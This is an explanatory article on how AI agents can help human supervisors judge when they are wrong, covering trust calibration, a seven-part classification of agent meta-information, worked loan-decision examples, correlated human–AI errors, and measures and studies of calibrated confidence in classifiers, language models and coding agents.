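# What an AI agent can tell its human supervisor: seven kinds of information for judging when it is wrong

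## The supervisor's decision and the seven kinds of information

An AI agent is an AI system that gives a recommendation or takes actions on someone's behalf. Lenders use such systems to score loan applicants, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and hospitals to suggest diagnoses. Newer agents built on language models write software and operate websites. In many of these settings, a human supervisor decides whether to accept or override the agent's answer and is responsible for the result. A wrong recommendation usually looks much like a right one, so researchers have long studied what else an agent could provide to help its supervisor tell them apart.

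*Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022), a survey of this research, opens with the example of a parole hearing. A hearing examiner must decide whether to release an inmate, with help from an agent that reviews the inmate's record and recommends approval or refusal. Suppose the examiner favours parole and the agent recommends refusal. The agent may have found a pattern in the record that the examiner missed, or it may have given weight to a detail that has no bearing on this inmate. The examiner cannot tell which from the recommendation alone. Although the agent was introduced as a partner, the examiner is legally and ethically responsible for the decision, and is therefore the agent's supervisor.

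### Trust calibration and meta-information

Cancro and colleagues use the term trust calibration for the examiner's task of deciding case by case whether to trust the agent, so that trust matches the agent's reliability. The idea goes back to Bonnie Muir, who argued in 1987 that people who supervise machines must learn to match their trust to the machine's trustworthiness and use the machine accordingly. In *Trust in automation*, a review of the research that followed, Lee and See distinguish calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do, from resolution, how finely that trust tracks differences in what the automation can do. The parole examiner needs both, because an examiner who accepts nine in ten recommendations from an agent that is right nine times in ten has about the right level of trust overall, but may still be rejecting correct recommendations and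 accepting wrong ones.

Accepting the agent when it is wrong is overreliance, and overriding it when it is right is underreliance. Both have done harm. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Cancro and colleagues cite a case in which the operators of a Patriot missile system shot down a friendly Royal Air Force jet because they trusted the system's targeting. As an example of underreliance, they quote an estimate that pretrial detention rates would have fallen by 41.9%, with no increase in crime, if judges had agreed with an agent's predictions of which defendants would fail to appear in court.

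To avoid both errors, the supervisor needs meta-information, which is information from the agent, beyond its answer, that helps the supervisor decide whether to accept the answer. Military researchers already used the term more broadly. In *The Role of Meta-Information in C2 Decision-Support Systems*, a study of command and control, Pfautz, Roth and colleagues (2006) applied it to any qualifier of information that affects how a commander processes the information, understands the situation or makes decisions. In one of their examples, a report of the adversary's position is 30 hours old, so the commander sends a scout to confirm it before moving. They also observed that the same fact can be plain information in one job and meta-information in another. For example, a sensor's condition is plain information to the person who manages the sensor, but meta-information to the officer who picks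 targets from its reports, because it gives the officer a reason to believe or doubt them. Cancro and colleagues narrow the term to what the agent passes to its supervisor.

### Why test accuracy does not settle a single case

The most familiar figure about an agent is its test accuracy, the share of correct answers on cases that its developers kept out of the training data. Cancro and colleagues count this figure as meta-information and argue that it is seldom enough. If the parole agent scored 99%, the examiner would know that about one recommendation in a hundred is wrong, but couldn't tell from this figure whether the current one is.

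An average can hide large differences between cases. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) trained a simple model on the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict who would reoffend. The model was right on 67.1% of the test cases. But for a small group of defendants, changing only their race reversed the prediction. The model's confidence in these predictions averaged 52%, close to a coin toss, and never exceeded 54%. A judge who knew only the overall accuracy would have trusted these predictions as much as the others.

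Test accuracy also describes only cases that resemble the test cases. If a parole board in another state adopted the Broward County model, the 67.1% would still describe only Broward County. The inmate before the board might be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data on which the developers trained and tested the agent, and the board couldn't tell this from the accuracy figure. This second gap is in some ways worse than the first, because the error rate for an unfamiliar kind of case is unknown, whereas an examiner who knows that one answer in a hundred is wrong at least has a rate to work with.

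### How the survey arrived at seven kinds

Cancro and colleagues wanted to classify the other information an agent could supply, partly because researchers were using the same words with different meanings. In their reading, participants in one study of "confidence" saw the agent's past success rate, while those in another saw how closely the present case matched the training data. The results of two such studies can appear to agree or disagree about confidence even though the studies tested different things.

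Cancro and colleagues began their survey with seed papers found on Google Scholar using the keywords "trust", "trust calibration" and "calibrate trust". They read across research on automation, explainable AI, decision aids and robotics, and added relevant papers from the reference lists. They considered only one human supervising one agent, and only decisions about individual cases, which left out teams of agents and the growth of trust over long periods of use. They grouped the information that agents in these papers gave to people, and named each group with a term that several papers shared or that seemed to fit best. The classification rests on their judgement, and they do not report how many papers they read or any test of whether a second reader would group the information the same way.

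They arrived at seven kinds of content. The sample messages below are theirs, shortened.

| Kind | What the agent supplies | Sample message |
|---|---|---|
| Case-based information | The agent shows individual past examples, with their outcomes, beside the present case. | The closest match in the training data is this case, and it ended in success. |
| Sensitivity | The agent shows how far inputs would have to change for the answer to change. | The object would have to weigh 250 lb more before I could not carry it. |
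| Influence | The agent shows how much each input contributed to the answer. | Prior convictions and age did most to drive this decision. |
| Confidence or risk | The agent estimates the probability that its answer is right or its action will succeed. | I estimate a 57% risk of damage to my equipment in this task. |
| Historic performance | The agent gives success statistics over past cases relevant to the present one. | I have done this mission in similar conditions and succeeded 80% of the time. |
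| Uncertainty | The agent estimates how much it does not know about the case, including how far the case lies from its training data. | There is a 20% chance that this object is of a kind I have not trained on. |
| Logic rationale | The agent gives its reasons or reasoning steps, as rules or in words. | I am going to collect red resources because you are low on them. |

The survey also classifies messages by their form (words, numbers or graphics), by whether the supervisor can interact with them, and by whether they come before, with or after the answer.

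A confidence figure, a success rate or a warning that the case is unfamiliar bears directly on how likely the answer is to be wrong. The other four kinds of information are influential inputs, similar cases, sensitivity and stated reasons. They give the supervisor something to check, so they are useful only if the supervisor knows enough to check it. For example, an examiner who learns that age drove a refusal still has to judge whether age should count so much for this inmate.

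The difficulty with all seven kinds of information is that they come from the system whose answer is in doubt. Cancro and colleagues compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overrate their skill. An agent with a faulty model of parole cases may well compute its confidence from the same faulty model. The supervisor therefore wants a warning in exactly the cases where nothing in the agent's calculation marks the answer as wrong.

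### The four styles behind the classification

Part of the classification descends from earlier work on a different question. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, wanted to know what explanations might satisfy European data-protection law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of significant automated decisions about them. They reviewed both legal discussions and technical proposals, kept the methods that work with any learning algorithm, and condensed them into four styles:

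- Input influence is a list of the input variables with a measure of how strongly each one counted for or against the decision.
- Sensitivity is a statement, for each variable, of how much its value would have to differ to change the decision.
- A case-based explanation is the case from the training data that most resembles the present one.
- A demographic explanation consists of aggregate statistics on outcomes for people in the same category, such as an age group, an income level or an occupation.

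They wrote examples of each style by hand for fictional people, including applicants who had been refused a personal loan, and asked members of the public how just the decisions seemed.

Dodge and colleagues then wrote programs that generate all four styles of explanation for the same defendant from the Broward County data. They called input influence and demographic explanations global because these describe the model or its training data as a whole, and sensitivity and case-based explanations local because these concern one defendant. Cancro and colleagues cite this later paper and keep input influence, sensitivity and case-based explanation in their classification with little change. They place demographic statistics, such as the share of people aged 18 to 29 who reoffended, under historic performance.

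The four styles began as explanations for the people affected by a decision. Someone who has been refused a loan wants to know whether the lender was fair, and perhaps what to do differently next time, so it is useful for them to learn that another £2,000 of income would have brought approval. The loan officer who has to confirm or reverse the refusal needs to know how likely it is to be a mistake. The officer cannot judge that from the £2,000 figure, which shows that the applicant was close to the approval threshold but not whether the threshold is in the right place.

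### When to accept the agent's answer

If both possible mistakes are equally costly, the supervisor should accept the agent's answer when, given everything the supervisor knows, it is more likely to be right than the alternative. Unequal costs move the threshold. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's answer is right, *A* the cost of accepting a wrong answer and *B* the cost of overriding a right one. Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *A*, and overriding has an expected cost of *p* × *B*. Accepting is therefore better when

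*p* > *A* / (*A* + *B*).

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with unequal losses. A person who leaves the umbrella at home on a wet day loses 100 points, and a person who carries it on a dry day loses 50. The person should therefore take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds 50 / (100 + 50), or one in three, even though a dry day is still more likely at that point. These losses are not among the seven kinds of information because they do not come from the agent, but Cancro and colleagues acknowledge that the consequences of a task change the threshold for trust.

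An invented loan decision shows the rule at work. An agent scores each applicant with the formula

*z* = −1 + 0.05 × income in thousands − 0.8 × missed payments + 0.2 × years in job

and converts the score into a probability of repayment, 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)). It recommends approval when this probability is above 50%, which happens when *z* is above zero. The applicant earns 50 thousand, has missed two payments and has spent three years in the job. The score is −1 + 2.5 − 1.6 + 0.6 = 0.5, the probability of repayment is 62%, and the agent recommends approval. The supervisor is a loan officer whose own judgements are right 70% of the time. The officer has read the file and leans towards refusal.

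Suppose the officer knows only that the agent has been right on 87% of applications overall. The officer can combine the agent's judgement with their own using odds, the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. The agent's odds are 0.87 / 0.13 = 6.69 in favour of approval, and the officer's are 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33 in favour of refusal. If the two judgements err independently, the odds that approval is right are 6.69 / 2.33 = 2.87, a probability of 74%, so the officer should defer to the agent and approve the application.

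Now suppose that the agent also reports 62% confidence in this case, and that this confidence is calibrated, meaning that 62% of the answers it gives at that level are right. The odds that the agent is right drop to 0.62 / 0.38 = 1.63. The odds for approval become 1.63 / 2.33 = 0.70, a probability of 41%, so the officer should refuse.

Besides independence, both calculations assume for simplicity that repayment and default were equally likely before anyone looked at the file, and that the officer's 70% holds for this applicant as it does for the average one. If most applicants repay, the agent's 62% and the officer's judgement both already reflect that, so the calculation has to remove it once to avoid counting it twice.

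The 87% and the 62% can both be true. If an agent is right on 95% of the easier three quarters of its applications and 62% of the harder quarter, it is right on about 87% overall. This applicant belongs to the harder quarter, so the officer should use the 62% instead of the average. Using both to work out the odds would count the agent's opinion twice.

The confidence message was useful because it changed the officer's decision from approving the loan to refusing it, which reduced the chance of being wrong from 59% to 41%. If wrongly approving and wrongly refusing a loan are equally costly, and the officer's and agent's errors are independent, the officer should side with whichever of them is more likely to be right on this case. The decision therefore depends on whether the agent's confidence is above or below 70%. Many true messages would not have changed it. If the agent had reported 75%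 or 95% confidence, the officer would still have approved the loan, as when knowing only the agent's overall accuracy.

Costs can make the same message worthless. If a default costs the bank three times as much as turning away a good customer, the threshold for approval is 75%, so the officer refuses at both 74% and 41%. If turning away a good customer costs twice as much as a default, the threshold is 33%, and the officer approves at both figures. The message is still as accurate in both cases, but it doesn't change the officer's decision.

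Guo and colleagues build a general measure on this principle. They define the value of a piece of information as the increase in expected payoff when an ideal decision-maker adds it to whatever a person's decisions already reflect. This value can be small because the information has little to do with the outcome or because the person has already used it. If the officer leans towards refusal because of the two missed payments, a message that the missed payments counted against the applicant may be correct but add nothing.

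Thinking in probabilities also complicates the usual definition of overreliance, which is accepting a wrong answer from the agent. Suppose an officer has only the 87% figure, approves at 74% or above, and later sees the applicant default. By the usual definition the officer over-relied on the agent, even though no better decision was available given what the officer knew. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that this definition confuses what a person believes about the agent with how well the person decides given those beliefs. They look only at cases where the person and the agent disagree, and compare how often the person goes with the agent to how often an ideal decision-maker would. A person who does so more often than the ideal over-relies, and one who does so less often under-relies. They measure separately the loss from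 accepting the right number of recommendations but the wrong ones. Their definition is better for judging people, but the usual one still works for counting errors, provided that nobody takes a single bad outcome as proof of a bad decision.

According to a footnote in the same paper, explanations of an agent's answer cannot change an ideal decision-maker's choice, because they only rework the case and the answer, which that decision-maker already has. But the ideal decision-maker also knows how often the agent is right on every sort of case. A loan officer does not know this, and would learn little about it by studying the formula. Messages from the agent are useful to the extent that they make up for this missing knowledge, and experiments with real people are needed to find out how far they do.

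### When supervisor and agent make the same mistakes

The loan calculation assumed that the officer and the agent judge applications independently. They may not, because both read the same credit file, and if the agent learned from the bank's past decisions, it may also have learned the habits of the bank's loan officers. The table below shows two ways 1,000 applications could turn out. In both, the officer is right on 700 and the agent on 870.

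| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 609 | 670 |
| Only the agent right | 261 | 200 |
| Only the officer right | 91 | 30 |
| Both wrong | 39 | 100 |

With independent errors, the agent and the officer disagree on 352 applications, and the agent is right on 261 of these, the 74% calculated earlier. With shared errors, they disagree on 230, and the agent is right on 200, or 87%. When they agree, it is right on 670 out of 770, also 87%. In the second bank, the officer's opinion therefore has no bearing on whether the agent is right, and whether they agree should not change anyone's confidence in the agent's answer.

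Messages from the agent can also help less in the second bank. Either bank would get 870 decisions right if it always followed the agent. If messages showed who was right every time officer and agent disagreed, the total would rise by 91 to 961 in the first bank, but by only 30 to 900 in the second. The remaining 100 errors in the second bank are cases where officer and agent agree on the wrong answer. A warning could in principle still prevent some of them, but the officer would have to act on it against their own judgement as well as the agent's, and has little reason to look for a warning about an answer that seems right.

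There is evidence that people and language models share errors. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) compared human predictions with those of language models on forecasting and social-science benchmarks, and found that the errors were positively correlated. When they told the models to focus on factors that others may have missed, the correlation fell but did not consistently disappear.

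Byun and Wilder also proved a result about supervisors who do not know exactly how good their agent is. In their model the human and the agent each make a noisy estimate of some quantity, and the human may adjust their own estimate in the light of the agent's. Suppose that the agent's estimates track the truth to at least some minimum degree, and that the two sets of errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. Then some adjustment is certain to lower the human's average squared error, wherever the agent's true quality lies within the range that the human thinks possible. If the errors may be positively correlated, such an adjustment exists only when

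γ < δ × *v*.

Here γ is the largest covariance between the two sets of errors that the human considers possible, δ is the smallest covariance between the agent's estimates and the truth, and *v* is the fraction of the variance in the human's estimates that is noise. The more the errors overlap, the better the agent or the worse the human has to be to justify using the agent. Byun and Wilder regard this as a drift towards automation, since the case for using the agent then depends on the human's estimates being poor. A supervisor who knew the agent's quality exactly could instead benefit from any information in the agent's estimates that was not already in their own.

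A supervisor may also fail to notice that the agent's evidence overlaps with their own. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A physician and an AI system each detect 70% of the people who have it and each wrongly flag 1% of those who don't. After one positive finding, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. After two, the chance is 83.1% if the findings rest on different evidence, such as a bedside examination and laboratory records. If both come from the same X-ray and the second only repeats the first, the chance stays at 6.5%. A physician who mistakes the repetition for confirmation could start treatment believing the chance is 83.1% when it is 6.5%.

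Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect. They measure the overlap as the fraction of the agent's evidence that the human already has. When the overlap is low, a person who ignores it still gains from the agent. At intermediate overlap, only a strong agent helps, and a weak one makes the person's decisions worse. At high overlap, either the person or the agent would do better alone than the person does with the agent's help. These results assume that the person keeps ignoring the overlap. In the same model, a person who allowed for it correctly would never do worse by hearing the agent's view.

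To allow for it, someone has to estimate how far the errors coincide, which requires records of both judgements and the correct answers. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) presents a statistical model that combines people's and machines' classifications and accounts for the different ways they express confidence. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* applies a model of this type to language models and estimates the correlation between human and machine from data. A bank could attempt the same if its officers recorded their first opinion before seeing the agent's recommendation. Its records would still have a gap, because the bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

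## The agent's confidence that it is right

In the loan example, the officer reversed the decision because of one message, in which the agent gave its confidence about this applicant as 62%. This is the agent's own estimate of its chance of being right, and the officer's calculation assumed it was accurate. Whether that assumption is safe depends on how the agent produced the number and whether anyone has compared its past estimates with results.

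Risk is the same kind of estimate for a harmful event. Approving this applicant is right if the applicant repays, so the message "62% likely to repay" gives both the confidence in the approval and a 38% risk of default. The officer can compare a confidence with their own chance of being right, but has to consider a risk together with the size of the harm. If a default would cost the bank £6,000, a 38% risk means an expected loss of £2,280. When a robot reports a 57% risk of breaking a £200 gripper, the expected loss is £114, which is less than the £500 expected loss from a 1% risk of wrecking a £50,000 arm.

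Cancro and colleagues consider the agent's confidence the easiest kind of information for supervisors to relate to and act on. They add that it may be hard to understand unless the supervisor knows what the number means and where it came from. "67% confident" could mean that a statistical model computed a probability of 67% for this case, or that a language model produced the characters "67%" as a likely continuation of its text.

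### Where the number comes from

A classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, usually computes a probability before it gives an answer, such as the loan agent's 62%. When the agent recommends refusal, its confidence is the probability of default, so an applicant with a 30% chance of repaying gets a refusal at 70% confidence. These probabilities take no extra computation, but the formula doesn't guarantee that they match actual outcomes. Neural networks often give probabilities that are too extreme. A common fix, temperature scaling, divides every score by a constant that developers choose by comparing past probabilities with results. With a constant of 2, the loan agent's score would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 and its confidence from 62% to 56%.

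A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each one. Averaging the logarithms of these probabilities over an answer gives a confidence figure. It measures how predictable the wording was, which is not quite the same as whether the answer is true. For example, a model may split its probability between "approve" and "grant the loan", although both are the same answer. A variant is to ask the model whether its answer is true and use the probability of the token "True". *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies selling access to their models often withhold token probabilities, and that training on human feedback can distort them.

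The supervisor can also ask the model how confident it is, which works with any language model. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that, for models trained to follow instructions, a stated figure can be better than token probabilities. But *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. For these models, the spread of token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence does.

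Another method is to ask the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in how it picks its words. A program groups the answers by meaning, so that different wordings of the same answer count together. If seven of the ten answers agree, the confidence is 70%. This takes ten times as much computation as a single answer, and it only detects errors that vary from one answer to the next. The loan agent's formula would recommend approval all ten times for the same applicant, giving 100% confidence in an answer with a 62% chance of being right.

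Finally, developers can train a probe, a small separate model that estimates the probability of success from another model's internal activations, the numbers that model computes on the way to an answer. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) attached a probe to a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. They stopped the model at several points in its reasoning, made it answer immediately several times at each point, and recorded the share of right answers. The probe learned to predict that share from the activations at the stopping point. Building a probe requires access to the model's internals and a supply of questions with known answers. Wang and colleagues note that probes tend to be less reliable on material unlike their training data.

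### Measuring calibration

Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the agent is right. In symbols,

P(answer is right | confidence = *p*) = *p* for every *p*.

To check this, someone has to collect past answers and find out which were right. Suppose the bank looks up ten loans the agent recommended that have since been repaid or gone into default.

| Agent's confidence | Recommendations | Right | Share right | Gap |
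|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 10 points |
| 80% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 5 points |
| 95% | 2 | 2 | 100% | 5 points |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |average confidence in group − share right in group|.

The weighted average gap is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.07, so the agent's confidence differs from its actual accuracy by 7 percentage points on average.

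The formula ignores the direction of the gaps. This agent is overconfident at 60% and 80% and underconfident at 95%. The result also depends on the grouping, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues warn. If the bank put all ten loans into one group, the average confidence would be 75%, the share right would be 70% and the ECE would fall to 0.05, because the errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Ten loans are also far too few to judge the agent's calibration. If one of the two loans at 95% had gone bad, the gap in that row would have been 45 points instead of 5.

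A model's calibration can get worse as its accuracy improves. Wang and colleagues found that training their model only to reach correct answers raised its average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks from 54% to 62%, but also raised its ECE from 0.101 to 0.130. On two sets of hard competition problems, the extra error came from overconfidence. On an easier set, MATH-500, the model's confidence was too low in every group. A supervisor who assumes that a more accurate new version of an agent is as well calibrated as the old one could therefore trust its confidence too much or too little.

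The same confidence figure also means different things coming from different agents. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had several models read values off images of charts and tables and state their confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 97% of its 102 answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 84%. Anthropic's Fable 5 was also right on 97%, but its stated confidence averaged only 89%.

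### Separating right answers from wrong ones

A perfectly calibrated agent can still be no help in judging a particular case. Suppose the loan agent had given a confidence of 70% for each of the ten loans above. It was right about seven of them, so its ECE would be zero. But an agent that always states its average accuracy only repeats the test accuracy, which the officer already had. The 62% figure changed the officer's decision because it was specific to the harder applicants.

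The usual measure of this separation is AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means every right answer ranks above every wrong one. The ten loans contain seven right recommendations and three wrong ones, which makes 21 pairs of one right and one wrong. The right recommendation has the higher confidence in 12 pairs and the same confidence in 7, so the AUROC is (12 + 3.5) / 21 = 0.74.

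The Brier score combines calibration and separation. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. On the same ten loans, the two ways of stating confidence compare as follows.

| | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of 60%, 80% or 95% | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| Confidence of 70% every time | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

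The agent with the worse calibration gives more useful messages, and its fault is easier to fix. With enough records, the bank could correct the calibration by relabelling 60% as 50%, 80% as 75% and so on, without changing the ranking. Relabelling would not make the other agent's figure informative, because that figure is always the same.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) describes an August 2026 test of ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. The researchers had the model pick 100 unsolved maths problems from geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, then give a probability for each. They removed problems that someone had already solved or that had no clear true-or-false form, which left 87. The model's average probability was 62%, but it resolved nine problems, or 10%. Its expected calibration error (ECE)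 was 0.513. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time.

Yet the AUROC was 0.714. The model resolved about 5% of the problems it rated below 70%, 18% of those it rated from 70% to 79%, and three of the eight it rated from 80% to 89%. It did not resolve the one problem it rated at 90%. A mathematician could save a good deal of time by using these ratings to decide which problems to try first, even though most of the problems rated 80% or higher stayed unsolved. The exact AUROC is uncertain because the model had only nine successes, some of them on closely related problems.

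On more ordinary questions, stated confidence can be quite good. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions with four options each. Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Five models did worse than that, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst at 0.367. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103, about level with a human volunteer who had a minute per question and internet access. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family, but newer models did not always beat older ones.

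### How people use a confidence figure

Even an accurate figure helps only if people make better decisions with it. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. They recruited 72 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to predict whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight attributes of each person, such as age, occupation and marital status, along with the proportion of people sharing each attribute who earned more than that amount. They practised on 20 cases with feedback and then did 40 more, gaining 5 cents for every correct final prediction and losing 2 cents for every wrong one.

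In each of the 40 trials, participants first made their own prediction. They then received information from an AI model and chose between its prediction and theirs. The researchers varied three things, which gave eight groups of nine people:

- Half the participants saw the model's confidence, worded as "correct N times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one". Cancro and colleagues read this as a past success rate, but N was the model's probability for the case, rounded.
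- Half saw the model's prediction. The other half had to decide whether to hand the case over to the model without knowing what it predicted.
- Half worked with a version of the model that lacked marital status, the most important attribute, and they knew that they had this extra information.

The researchers checked that the model's probabilities matched outcomes. They also drew equal numbers of cases from five confidence bands between 50% and 100%, so hard cases came up more often than in a random sample. As a result, the model was right on 75% of the trials, compared with 84% on ordinary test data. The participants' own predictions were right 65% of the time.

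Participants who saw the model's confidence figures chose its prediction more often overall, almost entirely because they followed it more when its confidence was above 80%. When its confidence was below 60%, they seemed to follow it slightly less than participants without the figures, who followed the model about equally often at every confidence level. The pattern also held for people who handed cases to the model without seeing its predictions. The figures therefore led people to trust the model more when it was more likely to be right, as designers hope, but the accuracy of their final predictions did not rise significantly. Knowing that they had an attribute the model lacked also did not significantly change how often participants relied on the model.

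Zhang, Liao and Bellamy suggest that the same cases were hard for both people and the model. When the model's confidence was high, participants usually agreed with it already, so few answers changed when they followed it more often. When its confidence was low, participants who rejected its prediction used their own instead, which was no better.

In their data, participants were less accurate than the model in every band of confidence, although the difference was smaller on the hard cases. Because there were only two possible answers, exactly one side was right whenever a participant and the model disagreed, so the model was right in most of their disagreements in every band. A participant who knew only the band should therefore have followed the model every time. To do better, participants had to recognise which of their own predictions were unusually good. The loan officer is in a different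 position, because the officer is right 70% of the time and the agent has only a 62% chance of being right about this applicant.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy contrast their result with an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting deceptive text, in which the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%. In that experiment, almost anything that made people accept the AI's answers improved their accuracy, even though they also accepted more of its wrong answers. A rise in joint accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a message helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

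In a second experiment, nine new participants did the same task, but instead of the confidence figure they saw a bar chart of how much each attribute had pushed the prediction up or down. The researchers hoped that a chart without any long bars would warn people that the prediction was unreliable. They compared this group with the participants from the first experiment who had seen the full model's predictions, with or without confidence. The charts had no detectable effect on how often people followed the model, at any level of confidence, and did not improve accuracy. The experiment had enough people to detect a large effect but could easily have missed a moderate one.

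### Agents that act over many steps

All these figures concern a single answer. An agent that repairs software or operates a website may take dozens of steps, and its supervisor wants to know whether the whole attempt will succeed. If all 20 steps of an attempt must go right, and each has an independent 95% chance of doing so, the attempt will succeed only 36% of the time. Real agents sometimes notice and undo their mistakes, so this calculation is only a rough guide. Even so, confidence in the last step can be misleading, because that step may follow correctly from an earlier error.

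In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to predict whether they would succeed at 100 software tasks. They tested three models from late 2025. Each one estimated its chance of success before starting, partway through and after seeing the finished code.

| Model | Actual success | Average prediction after seeing the code | AUROC before starting | AUROC after seeing the code |
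|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three agents were heavily overconfident, and seeing the finished code did not help them separate successes from failures. They may have been slightly better at this before starting, but with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that plausible-looking code distracts from how difficult the task was. The confidence of the GPT and Claude agents usually fell as they worked, but it fell about as much in attempts that succeeded as in attempts that failed, so a supervisor who stepped in whenever confidence dropped would have interrupted both alike.

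Asking the agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate helped somewhat. In one case, a reviewing agent gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of being correct. An agent told to find problems traced the code further, noticed that a later function would still leave out the new field, and put the chance at 25%, and the fix did fail. Across all tasks, this instruction lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad code, which relabelling them could also have achieved. Claude's and Gemini's estimates fell further for bad code than for good code, but again the differences could be due to chance.

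#### Using the whole attempt

Developers can compute a confidence figure from the record of the agent's work instead of asking the agent for one. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) reduce the token probabilities from every step of an attempt to 48 numbers. These describe, for instance, how confidence changed from step to step, how unstable it was within a step, what it was at the start and end, and how long the attempt ran. They then train a logistic regression, the same kind of formula as the loan agent's, on past attempts with known results to convert the 48 numbers into a probability of success. The table gives ECE and AUROC for a version that keeps only the most useful of these numbers, on three sets of questions: factual (SimpleQA), graduate-level science (GPQA) and very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam).

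| Questions | Stated confidence | Token probabilities, last step | Whole attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 / 0.655 | 0.101 / 0.699 | 0.068 / 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 / 0.593 | 0.424 / 0.614 | 0.102 / 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 / 0.614 | 0.686 / 0.604 | 0.031 / 0.644 |

The calibration errors fall sharply, but part of that improvement is easy to get. On GPQA, temperature scaling of the last-step figure alone reduces the ECE to 0.139. Using the rest of the attempt mainly helps to separate right answers from wrong ones, raising the separation score from about 0.61 to 0.71. On Humanity's Last Exam, the whole-attempt figure is almost perfectly calibrated but separates right from wrong only a little better than the agent's own stated confidence.

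Calibration also transfers poorly between kinds of work. When Zhang, Xiong and Wu trained the formula on a different set of exam questions and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam, the ECE rose from 0.031 to 0.504, while the AUROC stayed at about 0.64. The formula still ranked right answers above wrong ones about as well, but its confidence figures were much less accurate. Training on seven sets of questions together worked better. On GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants that this formula had not been trained on, the ECE was 0.118, compared with 0.142 for a formula trained on GAIA itself. The formula trained on GAIA had the better AUROC, 0.686 against 0.647.

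Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, used the model's internal activations instead. They ran three open coding models on tasks in Bash (a command language), SQL (a database language) and Python. One of their two methods takes the activations at the end of each action, averages them over the attempt, compresses the result to 64 numbers and trains a probe on it. The other measures how far the activations move between steps. In all nine combinations of model and task, one of these methods had the best AUROC. For the largest model on SQL, the AUROC was 0.84 with the probe, 0.74 with Zhang, Xiong and Wu's method and 0.62 with token probabilities.

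Their results also include a real case like the agent that always says 70%. For one model on Python tasks, recalibrated token probabilities had an ECE of 0.002 and an AUROC of 0.52. The probe's ECE was worse, at 0.040, but its AUROC was 0.78. A buyer who compared only calibration error would choose the token probabilities, even though they barely distinguished correct outputs from incorrect ones. The models were fairly small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the probe requires access to activations, which users of commercial models don't normally have.

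#### Training the agent on outcomes

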